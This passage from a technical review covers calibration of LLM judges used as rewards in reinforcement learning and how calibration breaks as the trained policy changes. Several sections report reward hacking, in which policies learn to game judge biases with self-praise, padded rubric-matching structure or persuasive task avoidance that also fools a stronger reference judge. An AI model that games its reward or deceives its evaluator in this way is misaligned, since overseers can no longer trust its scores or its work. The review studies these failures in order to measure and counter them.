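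The ECE was 0.11, the same as the gap between 0.28 and 0.17. Overestimates and underestimates at different scores would have partly canceled in the gap but not in the ECE, so the judge must have overestimated at nearly every score.

The researchers attribute this to having fitted the parameters on answers of mixed difficulty, which did not suit a set in which 83% of the answers were wrong. Their other figures allow a rough check. At a threshold of 0.5, the judge accepted 65% of the correct answers and 9% to 10% of the wrong ones, so an accepted answer had only about a 58% chance of being correct. If 36% of the answers had been correct, as in the anchor set, that chance would have been 79% at the same error rates.

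If only the share of correct answers had changed, Bayes' rule would give the exact repair, which is to subtract the difference in log-odds:

log(0.36 / 0.64) − log(0.17 / 0.83) ≈ 1.01

Lowering b by 1.01 would turn a corrected score of 0.50 into 0.27. This would probably remove much of the error but not all of it, because the judge's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones had also changed. AUROC, which doesn't depend on how common correct answers are, fell from 0.956 on the full training set to 0.89 on the hard problems. Some of that fall comes from leaving out the easy problems, on which a judge can score well just by recognizing that they are easy.

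The experiment changed the prompts as well as the answers, so it doesn't isolate the effect of policy distribution shift. The result is still a concern for ordinary training, because a mixed set of prompts contains hard ones. The judge may be too generous on those and too strict on the rest, while the average over all prompts looks acceptable.

*SCOPE* (2026) reports the same pattern for judges that compare two answers. Its method uses labelled examples to set a confidence threshold and withholds any verdict below it, so that at most 10% of the accepted verdicts should be wrong. When the threshold was fitted on RewardBench, an easier benchmark, up to 20% of accepted verdicts on harder benchmarks were wrong. Thresholds fitted on the harder benchmarks were too cautious for the easier one, where 3.5% to 6.7% of accepted verdicts were wrong. These error rates are not calibration errors, and the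 prompts again differed between benchmarks.

### How much the overconfidence cost

The policy trained on hard problems scored 74.1% on MATH500, while one trained on the same problems with the answer key scored 75.3%. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.17). Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute it to the judge's overconfidence, but another feature of the reward could also explain it.

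In this experiment, the reward was not simply the probability p that the answer was correct. It also gave partial credit for correct steps:

reward = p + (1 − p) × 0.5 × progress

Progress is the judge's estimate of the share of steps before the first error. Correct answers got an average reward of 0.73 and wrong ones 0.41, a margin of 0.32, compared with 1 under the answer key. In a separate sample, failed attempts had an average progress of 0.51. If the judge had given every wrong answer a p of 0, those answers would still have earned about 0.26 on average, so partial credit alone removes about a quarter of the answer key's margin. A run with recalibrated probabilities and the same partial credit would show how much of the rest of the reduction was due to calibration. The researchers propose recalibrating on about 100 labelled hard answers next.

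### The mathematics correction on other subjects

The same collection that supplied the anchors has 1,024 answers in each of four other domains. Besides MMLU-Pro, these are GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions, IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, and MBPP+, which contains programming tasks. The researchers applied the two mathematics parameters to all four and measured the ECE before and after:

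| Domain | Share correct | FxAI-DM, before | FxAI-DM, after | Softmax judge, before | Softmax judge, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (fitted here) | 0.36 | 0.084 | 0.048 | 0.133 | 0.062 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.48 | 0.096 | 0.074 | 0.094 | 0.115 |
| IFEval | 0.50 | 0.086 | 0.075 | 0.199 | 0.300 |
| GPQA | 0.39 | 0.118 | 0.088 | 0.100 | 0.110 |
| MBPP+ | 0.60 | 0.162 | 0.142 | 0.211 | 0.233 |

The correction improved FxAI-DM in every domain but made the softmax judge worse in all four new ones. Both judges used the same anchors, procedure and underlying language model, so whether a correction transfers depends on the judge's raw scores. On mathematics, the softmax judge needed a larger change than FxAI-DM, one that both compressed and lowered its scores, and that change did not suit the other domains. On IFEval, its raw scores were probably too low already, so lowering them further raised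 the ECE from 0.199 to 0.300.

Some large errors remain despite FxAI-DM's improvements. Of the programming answers it scored above 0.9 before correction, only 74% were correct, compared with 94% for MMLU-Pro. The researchers suggest that a judge that reads code without running it cannot detect a rare case that fails a hidden test. Refitting on 100 programming answers lowered the ECE from 0.142 to 0.090.

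This table covers changes of subject, with answers from fixed models. It gives little evidence about how a correction performs when one policy changes during training, but it shows that a correction that fits the anchors well can still fit the next set of answers poorly.

### Better calibration without a clearly better policy

FxAI-DM's lower calibration error did not lead to a significantly better policy. After 100 steps, these were the scores on MATH500:

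| Reward | MATH500 accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Coin flip | 72.8% |
| Softmax judge | 75.5% |
| FxAI-DM | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

The difference between the two judges was 1.3 points, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 3.1 (p = 0.16). Halfway through training, the softmax judge's policy was ahead, 74.8% to 73.9%. Testing one checkpoint twice gave results about a point apart, so neither difference is strong evidence that one judge is better.

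A small effect is plausible because the update subtracts each group's mean reward, which removes any error shared by all the answers in a group. In 57% of the groups, all eight answers were correct or all eight were wrong, so even a perfect judge would have provided no training signal. The judges differed moderately in the remaining groups. When exactly one answer was correct, FxAI-DM ranked it first 59.3% of the time and the softmax judge 52.3%.

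Even a significant difference would not have proved that calibration helps, because FxAI-DM also ranked answers better, and better ranking alone could have produced a better policy. To separate the two effects, a team could train a policy twice with the same judge, once with the fitted Platt parameters and once without.

All of these results come from one training run per reward, with one random seed, on one small policy and only in mathematics. The judge was about 16 times larger than the policy, which may have made the policy's mistakes unusually easy to spot. Agnihotri and Kapoor work for FuturixAI, which built FxAI-DM, so they have an interest in its success. The comparison with the softmax judge and the reported failures make the study more credible, but other teams have yet to repeat it with their own judges.

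### Judges trained on answers from older models

A judge can also get worse at ranking answers, and no monotone correction of its scores can repair that. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu et al., 2025) tested whether judges trained on the answers of weaker models can assess the answers of stronger ones. The weaker models solved 17% to 26% of the Olympiad-style mathematics problems used, and the stronger ones solved 42% to 50%. Each test pair had one correct and one wrong answer from the same model. A judge got credit only if it chose the correct answer in both presentation orders, so guessing independently each time would score 25%.

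The study measures the judges' accuracy, not their calibration. It covers three language models, each trained as a judge with three methods. On new mathematics problems, all nine judges trained on weaker models' answers were less accurate on stronger models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. On MMLU-Pro the declines were smaller, at most 1.8 points.

Stronger models' mistakes are apparently harder for any judge to recognize, as Zhou and colleagues also found, and this explains most of these declines. The same three language models without any judge training lost 3.5 points on average on the stronger models' answers, and the trained judges lost 3.6, so most of the decline is not evidence that the judges had gone out of date.

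Reinforcement learning normally keeps its prompts fixed, so the comparison closest to it uses new answers to problems from the judges' training set. On these answers, the trained judges lost 5.2 points on average and the untrained judges lost 4.2, so training on old answers may account for about one point of the decline.

Retraining gives better evidence that old training data makes judges worse at scoring new answers. On the stronger models' answers to new problems, judges trained on such answers beat judges trained on weaker models' answers in all nine comparisons, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. They did about a point worse on average on the weaker models' answers, so the gain came from training on the same kind of answer they were tested on, not from better training data in general.

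The change in a policy during training may be smaller than the gap between the weaker and stronger models. The stronger models solved roughly twice as many problems, whereas the policy in the FxAI-DM run improved by less than five points.

### Intervals that allow for a changed policy

Some methods estimate a range for the reference label instead of an exact score. Conformal inference does this with a labelled calibration set. It measures how far a predictor's output was from each label, finds the distance that, say, 90% of these errors do not exceed, and extends the range that far above and below each new prediction. If the new answers come from the same distribution as the calibration answers, at least 90% of the ranges will contain the reference label on average. The percentage of ranges that contain the label is called coverage.

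A changed policy breaks that guarantee. If the new policy produces more answers of a kind that the predictor judges inaccurately, the usual distance will be too short. Weighted conformal inference compensates by giving more weight to calibration errors on the kinds of answers that have become more common. But these weights, like the importance weights discussed earlier, are unreliable when computed from whole texts.

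*Reliable LLM-as-a-judge Evaluation via Transferable Calibration* (Noh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes robust weighted conformal inference, or RoWCI. The method reduces each answer to a judgment state, a few features that help explain the judge's errors, and computes the weights from these states. A classifier learns to tell the states of old answers from those of new ones. If it was trained on equal numbers of both and gives a state a 75% chance of being new, that state is three times as common among new answers as among old ones, and its calibration errors get a weight of 3.

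RoWCI's coverage was closer to the target than that of the compared methods, whether the change was in the model under evaluation, the response policy or the topic. The response policy test is relevant here, but coverage is a weaker requirement than calibration. A range from 0 to 1 always contains the label but gives the policy no useful information, much as a constant score can have an ECE of zero. Average coverage can also hide failures. If 80% of answers have 97% coverage and the other 20% have 62%, the average is still 90%.

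RoWCI also assumes that answers with the same judgment state have the same distribution of labels before and after the change. Unlabelled answers cannot confirm this. A fixed calibration map stays valid under a similar condition, but with one score instead of several features. Using more features makes the assumption more plausible, but the ranges will be wrong if the policy learns to write wrong answers whose states look like those of correct ones.

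In *Range-GRPO*, Lee, Noh and colleagues (2026) measured coverage while a policy was learning. GPT-2, a small 2019 language model, had to choose one of ten words according to a hidden ranking rule. They fitted the predictor and recorded its errors once, on 200 labelled prompts, then updated only the weights, using fresh unlabelled answers at every training step. Coverage averaged 93% over the whole of training, above the 90% target.

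The ranges were 0.36 wide on average, and the ten possible rewards were 0.1 apart, so a typical range contained three or four of them. The measurement was on-policy, but the features described the words themselves and no LLM judge was involved. It was also averaged over all of training, so coverage could have been lower near the end.

### Coding agents and open-ended answers

Outside mathematics, the available measurements mostly compare fixed policies. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained language models to predict whether a coding agent had fixed a software problem, with unit tests as the reference label. The judge trained on their best mix had an ECE of 0.080 on attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Flash and 0.121 on attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Max, a stronger agent. ECE was higher for the stronger agent with all five training mixes they tried.

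A change in success rates does not explain this result. The best mix had two successful attempts for every failure, which is very close to the stronger agent's 67% success rate and further from the weaker agent's 52%. If only the success rate mattered, the judge should have been better calibrated on the stronger agent. The judge was also worse at separating the stronger agent's successes from its failures (AUROC 0.755, compared with 0.805 for the weaker agent), so the stronger agent's attempts seem to be harder to judge.

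The same study links poor calibration to failed training. Two early judges were almost equally good at picking the best of several attempts, but one had three times the ECE of the other. Reinforcement learning went smoothly with the better-calibrated judge and collapsed with the other. The worse-calibrated judge's AUROC was also 0.095 lower, so poor ranking may have caused the collapse. Shum and colleagues measured calibration and ranking on a fixed set of attempts, so the study doesn't show how either changed during training.

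There seem to be no comparable on-policy measurements of a judge's calibration for summaries, advice and other open-ended answers. The nearest evidence concerns reward models. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann and Ishida, 2025) describes how reward models become inaccurate during summarization and chatbot training as the policy's answers drift from those the reward models were trained on.

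Raters could run a useful test with 1,000 labels instead of 25,600 by labeling 200 answers from each of five checkpoints. That is about as many labels as the anchors for FxAI-DM. For accept-or-reject labels, the 95% margin of error on each checkpoint's mean residual would be about 0.07, even with an uninformative judge. This is small enough to detect an error as large as the one on hard mathematics problems, but perhaps not the smaller one on the full training set.

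## Whether a correction helps when the policy learns what the judge over-scores

In Agnihotri and Kapoor's main run, the judge underrated the policy's answers throughout, as we would expect when a policy is more accurate than the anchors. Training against a judge can also produce the opposite error. If the judge overrates some kind of bad answer, the policy gets high rewards for it and writes more of it. When a policy raises its reward this way without giving better answers, researchers call it reward hacking.

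Training on the judge's scores shifts the policy's answers toward ones the judge over-scores, so a correction fitted before training may leave scores increasingly too high. A new subject or a different model changes the answers for reasons unrelated to the judge's mistakes, so the corrected scores can be either too high or too low.

### How training selects for the judge's errors

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as a sum:

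score = true quality + bias + noise

In their definition, reward hacking occurs when the average bias rises during training while the average true quality stays level or falls.

Noise varies at random from answer to answer, so the policy cannot learn to produce it. On average, noise raises the scores of high-scoring answers, but it did the same for the high-scoring anchors, so a map fitted to the anchors already accounts for this.

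A calibration map fitted to the base policy's answers can become wrong after training if the judge's bias depends on a feature of the answer. Ignoring noise, suppose a judge adds 0.2 to the score of any answer in a certain style. Among the base policy's answers that score 0.7, 10% have the style and a true quality of 0.5, and the rest have a true quality of 0.7. The average true quality of all these answers is 0.68, so the map turns 0.7 into 0.68. After training, 90% of the answers that score 0.7 have the style. The average true quality at that score is now 0.52, but the map still gives 0.68, which is 0.16 too high.

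If the judge added 0.2 to every answer, the map would subtract the same amount before and after training. Even without a map, the group's baseline would remove it. With the style bonus, the baseline removes only the group's average bonus, which leaves these contributions to the advantage before any division:

| Share of the group with the style | Answer with the style | Answer without it |
|---|---|---|
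| 10% | +0.18 | −0.02 |
| 50% | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| 90% | +0.02 | −0.18 |

An answer with the style always scores 0.2 higher than an equally good answer without it, so an answer of quality 0.5 with the style outscores one of quality 0.6 without it. Training therefore favors the style until every answer in the group has it. The bonus then cancels within the group, but training still doesn't favor dropping the style, because an equally good answer without it would score 0.2 lower.

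A correction that could detect the style would subtract 0.2 from only those answers, much as the length correction does. This isn't possible using the score alone, because a 0.7 may or may not include the bonus. A monotone map also can't fix the order of answers that the bonus has misranked.

### A judge with a known bias

In real judges, several biases mix and nobody observes the true quality, so Wang and colleagues built a reward with one known bias. Qwen3.5-27B scored each answer against a rubric (a list of criteria for a good answer). It also checked separately for one irrelevant feature, and answers with that feature got a bonus of 0.5. Each training run used one of four features: certain words, a certain tone, a certain layout, or praise of the answer itself. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on an instruction-following dataset and on HealthBench.

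The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs. The total reward kept rising while the rubric score without the bonus levelled off or fell. The researchers dated the start of hacking to when both the gap between the two scores and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature were rising. Hacking began between step 68 and step 478, depending on the run. They suspect that the feature was too rare in the other two runs for the policy to discover it in time.

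On both datasets, hacking began earlier when the feature had correlated with good answers during the first 60 steps. This is a problem for a correction fitted early, because labels from that period would make the feature look like a sign of quality.

In the layout run, the feature took about 140 steps to spread from 20% to 30% of answers, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of producing the layout. GRPO may also contribute because it divides by the standard deviation of rewards in each group. If the answers in a group are otherwise equally good, a positive bonus of any size produces the same advantages. A correction that removed only part of a bias might therefore do little to slow its spread.

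The damage varied across the hacked policies. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8 and a policy trained without the bonus scored 47.4. The policy that learned to praise its own answers scored 36.1, but the two that learned to use certain words or a certain tone scored 44.4 and 43.2, slightly above the untrained model. After training on the instruction-following data, all three hacked policies scored below the untrained model on a related benchmark. The reference score without the bonus came from a language model, which has its own biases.

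### A Platt correction that stayed fixed

Unlike the experiment with the planted bias, *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) calibrated its judges, under conditions that should have favored a fixed correction. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the task was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Eight judges with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters graded the solutions without seeing the answer key. Wang fitted Platt scaling for each judge on answers that these same policies wrote before reinforcement learning, then froze it.

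For each of 12 pairings of a policy and a judge, Wang set a threshold on the corrected score that 80% of correct answers passed at the start. The share of wrong answers that passed the same threshold then rose in every pairing. These are five of them:

| Judge | Policy | Wrong answers accepted, start | Wrong answers accepted, steps 101–150 | Test accuracy, start | Test accuracy, step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
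| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5B | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

In the first pairing, an accepted answer had roughly a 40% chance of being correct at the start. By the end, the judge accepted practically every test answer, so that chance fell to about 9%. This is Case B in an actual training run, with the correction fitted on the right policy and the right kind of problem.

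No pairing's average test accuracy rose by more than 0.04 at any checkpoint. Wang repeated the training with the answer key as the reward to see whether the method could do better. The larger policy's accuracy then rose by 5.4 percentage points, so the judge caused its earlier lack of progress. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, which is within sampling error, so its flat accuracy may have other causes.

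Agnihotri and Kapoor's correction may have fared much better because their judge was much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC was 0.956, compared with 0.68 to 0.89 for Wang's judges at the start. Across Wang's 12 pairings, judges with a higher initial AUROC tended to be harder to exploit (rank correlation −0.69). The length of training is unlikely to explain the difference, because Agnihotri and Kapoor's run lasted 100 steps and exploitation in Wang's pairings was usually well under way by step 50. The quality of the judge may therefore matter more than how carefully a team fits the correction.

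Rising accuracy does not prove that a judge is safe. In 33 of 42 runs, exploitation began before the accuracy of the training samples peaked. Some of that rise was also less valuable than it looked, because in four pairings that Wang checked, it came mostly from the policy's random samples moving closer to the answers it was already most likely to give.

Every run used the correction, so the experiment doesn't show whether raw scores would have done worse. It also used no KL penalty, and each pairing had only two to four runs.

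### Two judges grading the same answers

Open-ended answers have no answer key, so researchers often use a stronger judge as the reference. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on medical and scientific questions, with GPT-4o mini checking each answer against a rubric. Every 20 training steps, GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded the policy's answers to questions from other datasets. The researchers did not use Sonnet for the training reward because it cost about 20 times as much as GPT-4o mini.

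With the 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, both judges' scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's climbed to 72%. The gap widened from 29 points to as much as 44. A correction that subtracted the original 29 points would have left the scores up to 15 points too high. On scientific questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600.

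The disagreement ran almost entirely one way. These are the shares of rubric criteria at step 600:

| | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Training judge marked as met | 87.7% | 89.5% |
| Stronger judge marked as met | 48.7% | 46.0% |
| Only the training judge marked as met | 41.5% | 43.4% |
| Only the stronger judge marked as met | 2.5% | 0.1% |

The training judge therefore accepted about four in five of the criteria that the stronger judge rejected.

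Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in either judge cannot explain why one curve fell while the other rose, because it would only shift a whole curve up or down. They acknowledge that the stronger judge's errors might have changed with the policy. Hacking is still the more likely explanation, because late answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which satisfy criteria about structure but add little content.

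The paper's remedy is to leave randomly chosen criteria out of the reward at each step. All answers to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so a shortcut that satisfies one criterion adds nothing to the reward when that criterion is left out. Dropping about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score over steps 400 to 600 from 50.4% to 57.4% on science and from 28.2% to 30.1% on medicine. The share of wrongly credited criteria fell from 37.3% to 29.5% on science and from 40.4% to 37.2% on medicine.

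The medical gain may be due to chance, because nearly every setting had a single run. In the one setting with two runs, a 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions, the method scored 26.2% and 23.1%, compared with 23.2% without it. The science gain is larger, but that policy still lost 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Dropout also differs from calibration because it changes what the reward measures, not how the final score maps to quality.

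*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found that gains under weak judges did not carry over to a panel of stronger ones. Better judges reduced the problem, but answers still became more complete while getting less accurate, less concise and worse overall when graded without the rubric. A score that matched the rubric perfectly would not have prevented this, because the rubric mostly rewarded answers for including things.

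### When the reference judge is wrong too

Developers can also fine-tune the judge on reference labels, which is much more flexible than rescaling because the judge can use everything in the answer. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models to predict the 0-to-9 scores of a larger model, gpt-oss-120b. The training answers came from a pool of other models. Some judges gave a score immediately and others reasoned first. The researchers then trained three policies against these judges for up to 1,200 steps, with the probability-weighted score as the reward, and had gpt-oss-120b grade the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

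Agreement with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed set of answers did not predict which judges would hold up:

| Training judge | Agreement on fixed answers | gpt-oss-120b's score for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell late in training |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from gpt-oss-120b | 89.7 | Fell late in training |
| 8B, reasoning, not taught from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 86.0 | Fell late in training |
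| 4B, reasoning, taught from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, taught from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |

Agreement here is Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Larger judges without reasoning delayed the decline but did not prevent it. A KL penalty did not prevent it either.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports another example from mathematics, in which the reward from a small fine-tuned judge diverged sharply from GPT-4o's verdicts after about 450 training iterations. The same model without fine-tuning showed no such divergence. Fitting a judge more closely to fixed answers can apparently make it easier to exploit.

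The policies' answers cast doubt on the apparent success of the two reasoning judges in the table. The policies improved slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then very quickly. When Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 outputs from a Llama 3.1 8B policy, they found that it had learned to avoid the task and persuade the judge that this was the right response. Its outputs also deceived gpt-oss-120b and won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons on the Arena-Hard benchmark, where GPT-4.1 was the judge.

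A calibration check against gpt-oss-120b would not have detected the problem, because the training judge and the reference both gave these outputs high scores, leaving a mean residual near zero. Calibration against a stronger judge is only as accurate as that judge's scores on the new answers, so a team also needs people to read some of them.

### Saturation is a separate failure

A judge can also stop being useful by giving nearly everything the top score, even if it never ranks a bad answer above a good one. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Correct Is Not Enough* while training a model to write plans that a second, frozen model turned into programs. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct graded the plans from 0 to 10 with a rubric. Of 600 logged samples from the policy, 573 (95.5%) got the top score. The mean was 0.990 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the other 27 averaged about 0.78.

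If top scores occurred independently, all eight plans would get the top score in 69% of groups of eight. Those groups could still provide a gradient because the full reward also included program tests and a measure of how much the plan helped the second model, but the judge's scores could no longer help to choose among the plans. The trained system solved 51.5% of the coding problems, compared with 52.3% when program tests were the only reward. With a reward model trained to compare good and flawed plans for the same problem, it solved 54.9%.

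The figure pools samples from the run, so it doesn't show whether training caused the saturation or the judge's scores were this high from the start. Either way, a correction f that depends only on the score gives all 573 samples the same value, f(1.0). Like the earlier rule that scored every answer 0.57, that value can be perfectly calibrated and still not help to choose between the samples.

Probability weighting can separate some of them, but it can saturate too. Most policies trained against Liu and colleagues' non-reasoning judges eventually reached the maximum score of 9, even though the reward was already a probability-weighted average.

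Another option is to ask the judge for a finer verdict. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared true-or-false verdicts on each rubric criterion with ratings from 0 to 10. Ratings produced fewer tied rewards in all eight settings and better average test scores in 10 of 16 comparisons. With the stronger of the two judges, GPT-OSS-20B, ratings led to better policies in seven of eight comparisons, even though its verdicts were less accurate. However, a finer scale only helps if the judge uses it. The judge that Han and colleagues tested could give decimals between 0 and 10 but almost always gave 10.

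### The case for weighting feedback by confidence

Calibration could plausibly help when a judge's preferences are weak. If a judge assigns one answer a 55% chance of being better, a full-sized update treats that answer as clearly better. Many such updates can add up to a strong tendency in the policy.

Liu (2026), in *Calibrating the Evaluator*, tested this with an agent that chooses among 11 strategies for answering. In each round, the agent draws a strategy according to its current weights, and an evaluator compares the result with that of a fixed strategy. Under the ordinary rule, a win raises the strategy's weight by 8% and a loss lowers it by 4%. In the calibrated version, the evaluator gives a probability c that the strategy's answer is better, isotonic regression adjusts it using recent rounds, and the update is

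new weight = old weight + 0.08 × (2c − 1)

The weights are then rescaled to sum to 1. A probability near 0.5 leaves the strategy's weight almost unchanged, and about 31% of the evaluator's probabilities fell between 0.4 and 0.6.

Liu measured how far preferences learned on one kind of task carried over to another. The coupling coefficient compares the final weights of an agent trained on text tasks and then visual ones with those of an agent trained only on visual ones, and does the same with the task types swapped. Calibration lowered the coefficient by 20% for text-to-visual transfer (0.924 to 0.744) and by 49% for visual-to-text transfer (1.580 to 0.806). When the ordinary rule treated wins and losses symmetrically, the reductions were 14% and 21%, so part of the larger effect came from that rule's extra weight on wins.

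This experiment directly compares feedback with and without calibration, which most of the training experiments don't do. But it has only five runs, and the paper is inconsistent about which models it used. It also measures coupling rather than answer quality, and an agent that never changed its weights would show no coupling however poor its answers were.

Besides changing how weak preferences are treated, the formula also makes updates from confident verdicts larger. At the average weight of 1/11, an ordinary win adds about 0.007. Before rescaling, the calibrated rule adds 0.008 when c is 0.55 and 0.08 when c is 1, so a confident verdict counts about 11 times as much as an ordinary win. Larger steps can overwrite earlier preferences faster, which alone might reduce coupling.

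The biggest difference from reinforcement learning is that only the weights of 11 fixed strategies change. Unlike a policy whose parameters change, the agent cannot develop a new kind of answer that deceives the judge. Smaller updates for uncertain verdicts might still reduce noise in reinforcement learning, provided the algorithm doesn't divide by each group's standard deviation, which would restore their size. But they would not stop a policy from exploiting the judge's confident errors. Liu suspects that confident preferences account for the remaining coupling, and in Wang's experiment a fluent solution with a wrong final sum still got a corrected score of 0.82.

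## Whether recalibrating during training restores validity

A team can refit an outdated correction while training continues. The cheapest method uses only the judge's current scores. Another reweights labels the team already has. The most direct and most expensive method is to label some of the policy's current answers.

### Renormalizing the current scores

Suppose a team rescales every new batch of scores so that their distribution again matches the human ratings of the base policy's answers. This needs no new labels, but it fixes the result in advance, because the corrected mean equals the old human mean whatever the policy has learned. In the running example, the base policy's accuracy was 0.50:

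| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Mean score after the fixed map | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Mean score after renormalizing | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In Case A, renormalizing hides a real improvement of 30 points and does worse than the old map. In Case B, it removes the inflation, but only because accuracy did not change, and the scores of individual answers are still wrong. If renormalizing also matches the old standard deviation, accepted answers score 0.63 and rejected answers score −0.23, while the true shares of correct answers are 0.53 and 0.33.

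GRPO would cancel most of this, so the harm falls mainly on decisions that use the absolute score, such as when to stop training.

The streaming quantile matching of Subasic and colleagues avoids the problem by updating the human distribution too, which requires labels. Each labelled answer adds its judge score to one set of running counts and its human rating to another, and the algorithm recomputes the quantile map from both without changing the judge.

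The researchers tested this on fixed datasets, where labels arrived one at a time but the kind of answer never changed. Across the incremental methods they compared, stopping after 200 labels typically gave about the same error as using the whole pool, and it worked better than five rules for detecting convergence. During reinforcement learning, stopping would turn the method back into a fixed correction. Even without stopping, the counts keep every old label, so after 200 labels from the base policy and 50 from the current one, four fifths of the data still describe the base policy. Counting only recent labels would help, but it would make the calibration map noisier.

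### Reweighting old labels

Off-policy corrected reward modeling, the method of Ackermann and Ishida, updates the judge itself without new labels. The judge here is a reward model R, trained on pairs of answers in which a rater preferred one. Training minimizes the average of

loss = −log sigmoid(R(preferred answer) − R(rejected answer))

All the pairs come from the base policy, so as their number grows, the reward model approaches the best possible fit to the base policy's answers. But training requires the best fit to the current policy's answers, which is usually a different model once the policy has changed. Such an estimate is statistically inconsistent, because even unlimited data from the base policy would not bring it to the right value.

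The argument applies only if the reward model cannot represent the raters' preferences exactly. If it could, the same model would be best for both policies. This limitation is extreme for a calibration map, because its only input is one number per answer.

The remedy applies the importance weights described earlier to each old pair of answers, y₁ and y₂:

w = [π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x)] / [π₀(y₁ | x) × π₀(y₂ | x)]

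These weights become unstable quickly because each probability is a product over tokens. In the chatbot experiments, answers had up to 106 tokens. If the current policy makes every token in two such answers 5% more likely, the pair's weight is 1.05²¹², or about 31,000. If it makes every token 5% less likely, the weight is about 0.00002.

A rough calculation shows how fast the useful data disappear. If the logarithm of π/π₀ is approximately normal, the effective sample size of the weighted pairs is

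effective share ≈ exp(−4 × KL)

where KL is the divergence of the current policy from the base policy. Ackermann and Ishida had 278,496 pairs. At a divergence of 1, these would be worth about 5,100 equally weighted pairs, at 2 about 93, and at 3 fewer than two. Their error bound points the same way, because it grows in proportion to the largest weight. Ten times the largest weight requires about a hundred times as many pairs to keep the sampling term of the bound unchanged. Importance weights gave worse-than-chance rankings of policies in *Causal Judge Evaluation* for similar reasons.

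To control this, the researchers raised the weights to the power 0.001, which reduces the pair's weight from 31,000 to 1.01. This keeps training stable, but the reward model then trains on almost the same data as before.

Retraining the reward model after every policy update would cost too much, so they worked in stages. Each stage retrains the reward model with weights for the current policy, then runs reinforcement learning for 100,000 samples. The policy at the start of the stage also becomes the new reference for the KL penalty. A larger reward model provided all the preference labels and judged the final answers against reference answers. These are the win rates:

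| Task and policy | Standard training | Two stages | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The gains are large for summaries and small for the chatbot, but reweighting may not explain most of them. In a separate comparison on summaries with one random seed, standard training reached 59.6% and the full method reached 71.7%. Training that changed only the KL reference and kept the original reward model reached 67.5%, which is about two thirds of the full method's improvement over standard training.

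Moving the reference loosens the penalty. If the reward stayed the same for three stages and each stage reached its optimum, the final policy would be

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(3r / β)

This is the optimum for a third of the original β. Ackermann and Ishida also tried other values of β in standard training, which helped, but less than their method did.

The remaining 4.2 points could come from the weights or from retraining the reward model. Exponents between 0.001 and 0.03 all beat standard training, with no clear trend. Testing an exponent of 0, which weights all pairs equally, would distinguish the two explanations, but the paper reports no result for it.

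### Adapting the judge to unlabelled answers

Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, also update the judge without new labels, but don't need probability ratios. Their reward model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers from which it computes the reward. A second network, the critic, estimates how far the embeddings of current answers are from those of the old labelled answers. The reward model is trained to shrink that distance while still ranking the old labelled pairs correctly.

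In one experiment, the reward model was adapted again after every epoch of PPO. The prompts were harmful-sounding questions, each of which the model clearly should either answer or refuse. Over three seeds, the policy trained with the adapted reward model improved faster than one trained with a fixed reward model and did better on held-out prompts.

The approach shares a weakness with renormalization. If training made the two sets of embeddings identical, the rewards would have the same distribution in both sets, so they would not show an increase in the share of good answers from 50% to 80%. Wu and Choudhury also warn that the model can match the embeddings through a shortcut unrelated to quality. A persuasive wrong answer could be embedded near the old correct ones, and without labels the team could not detect this.

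### How many new labels a check needs

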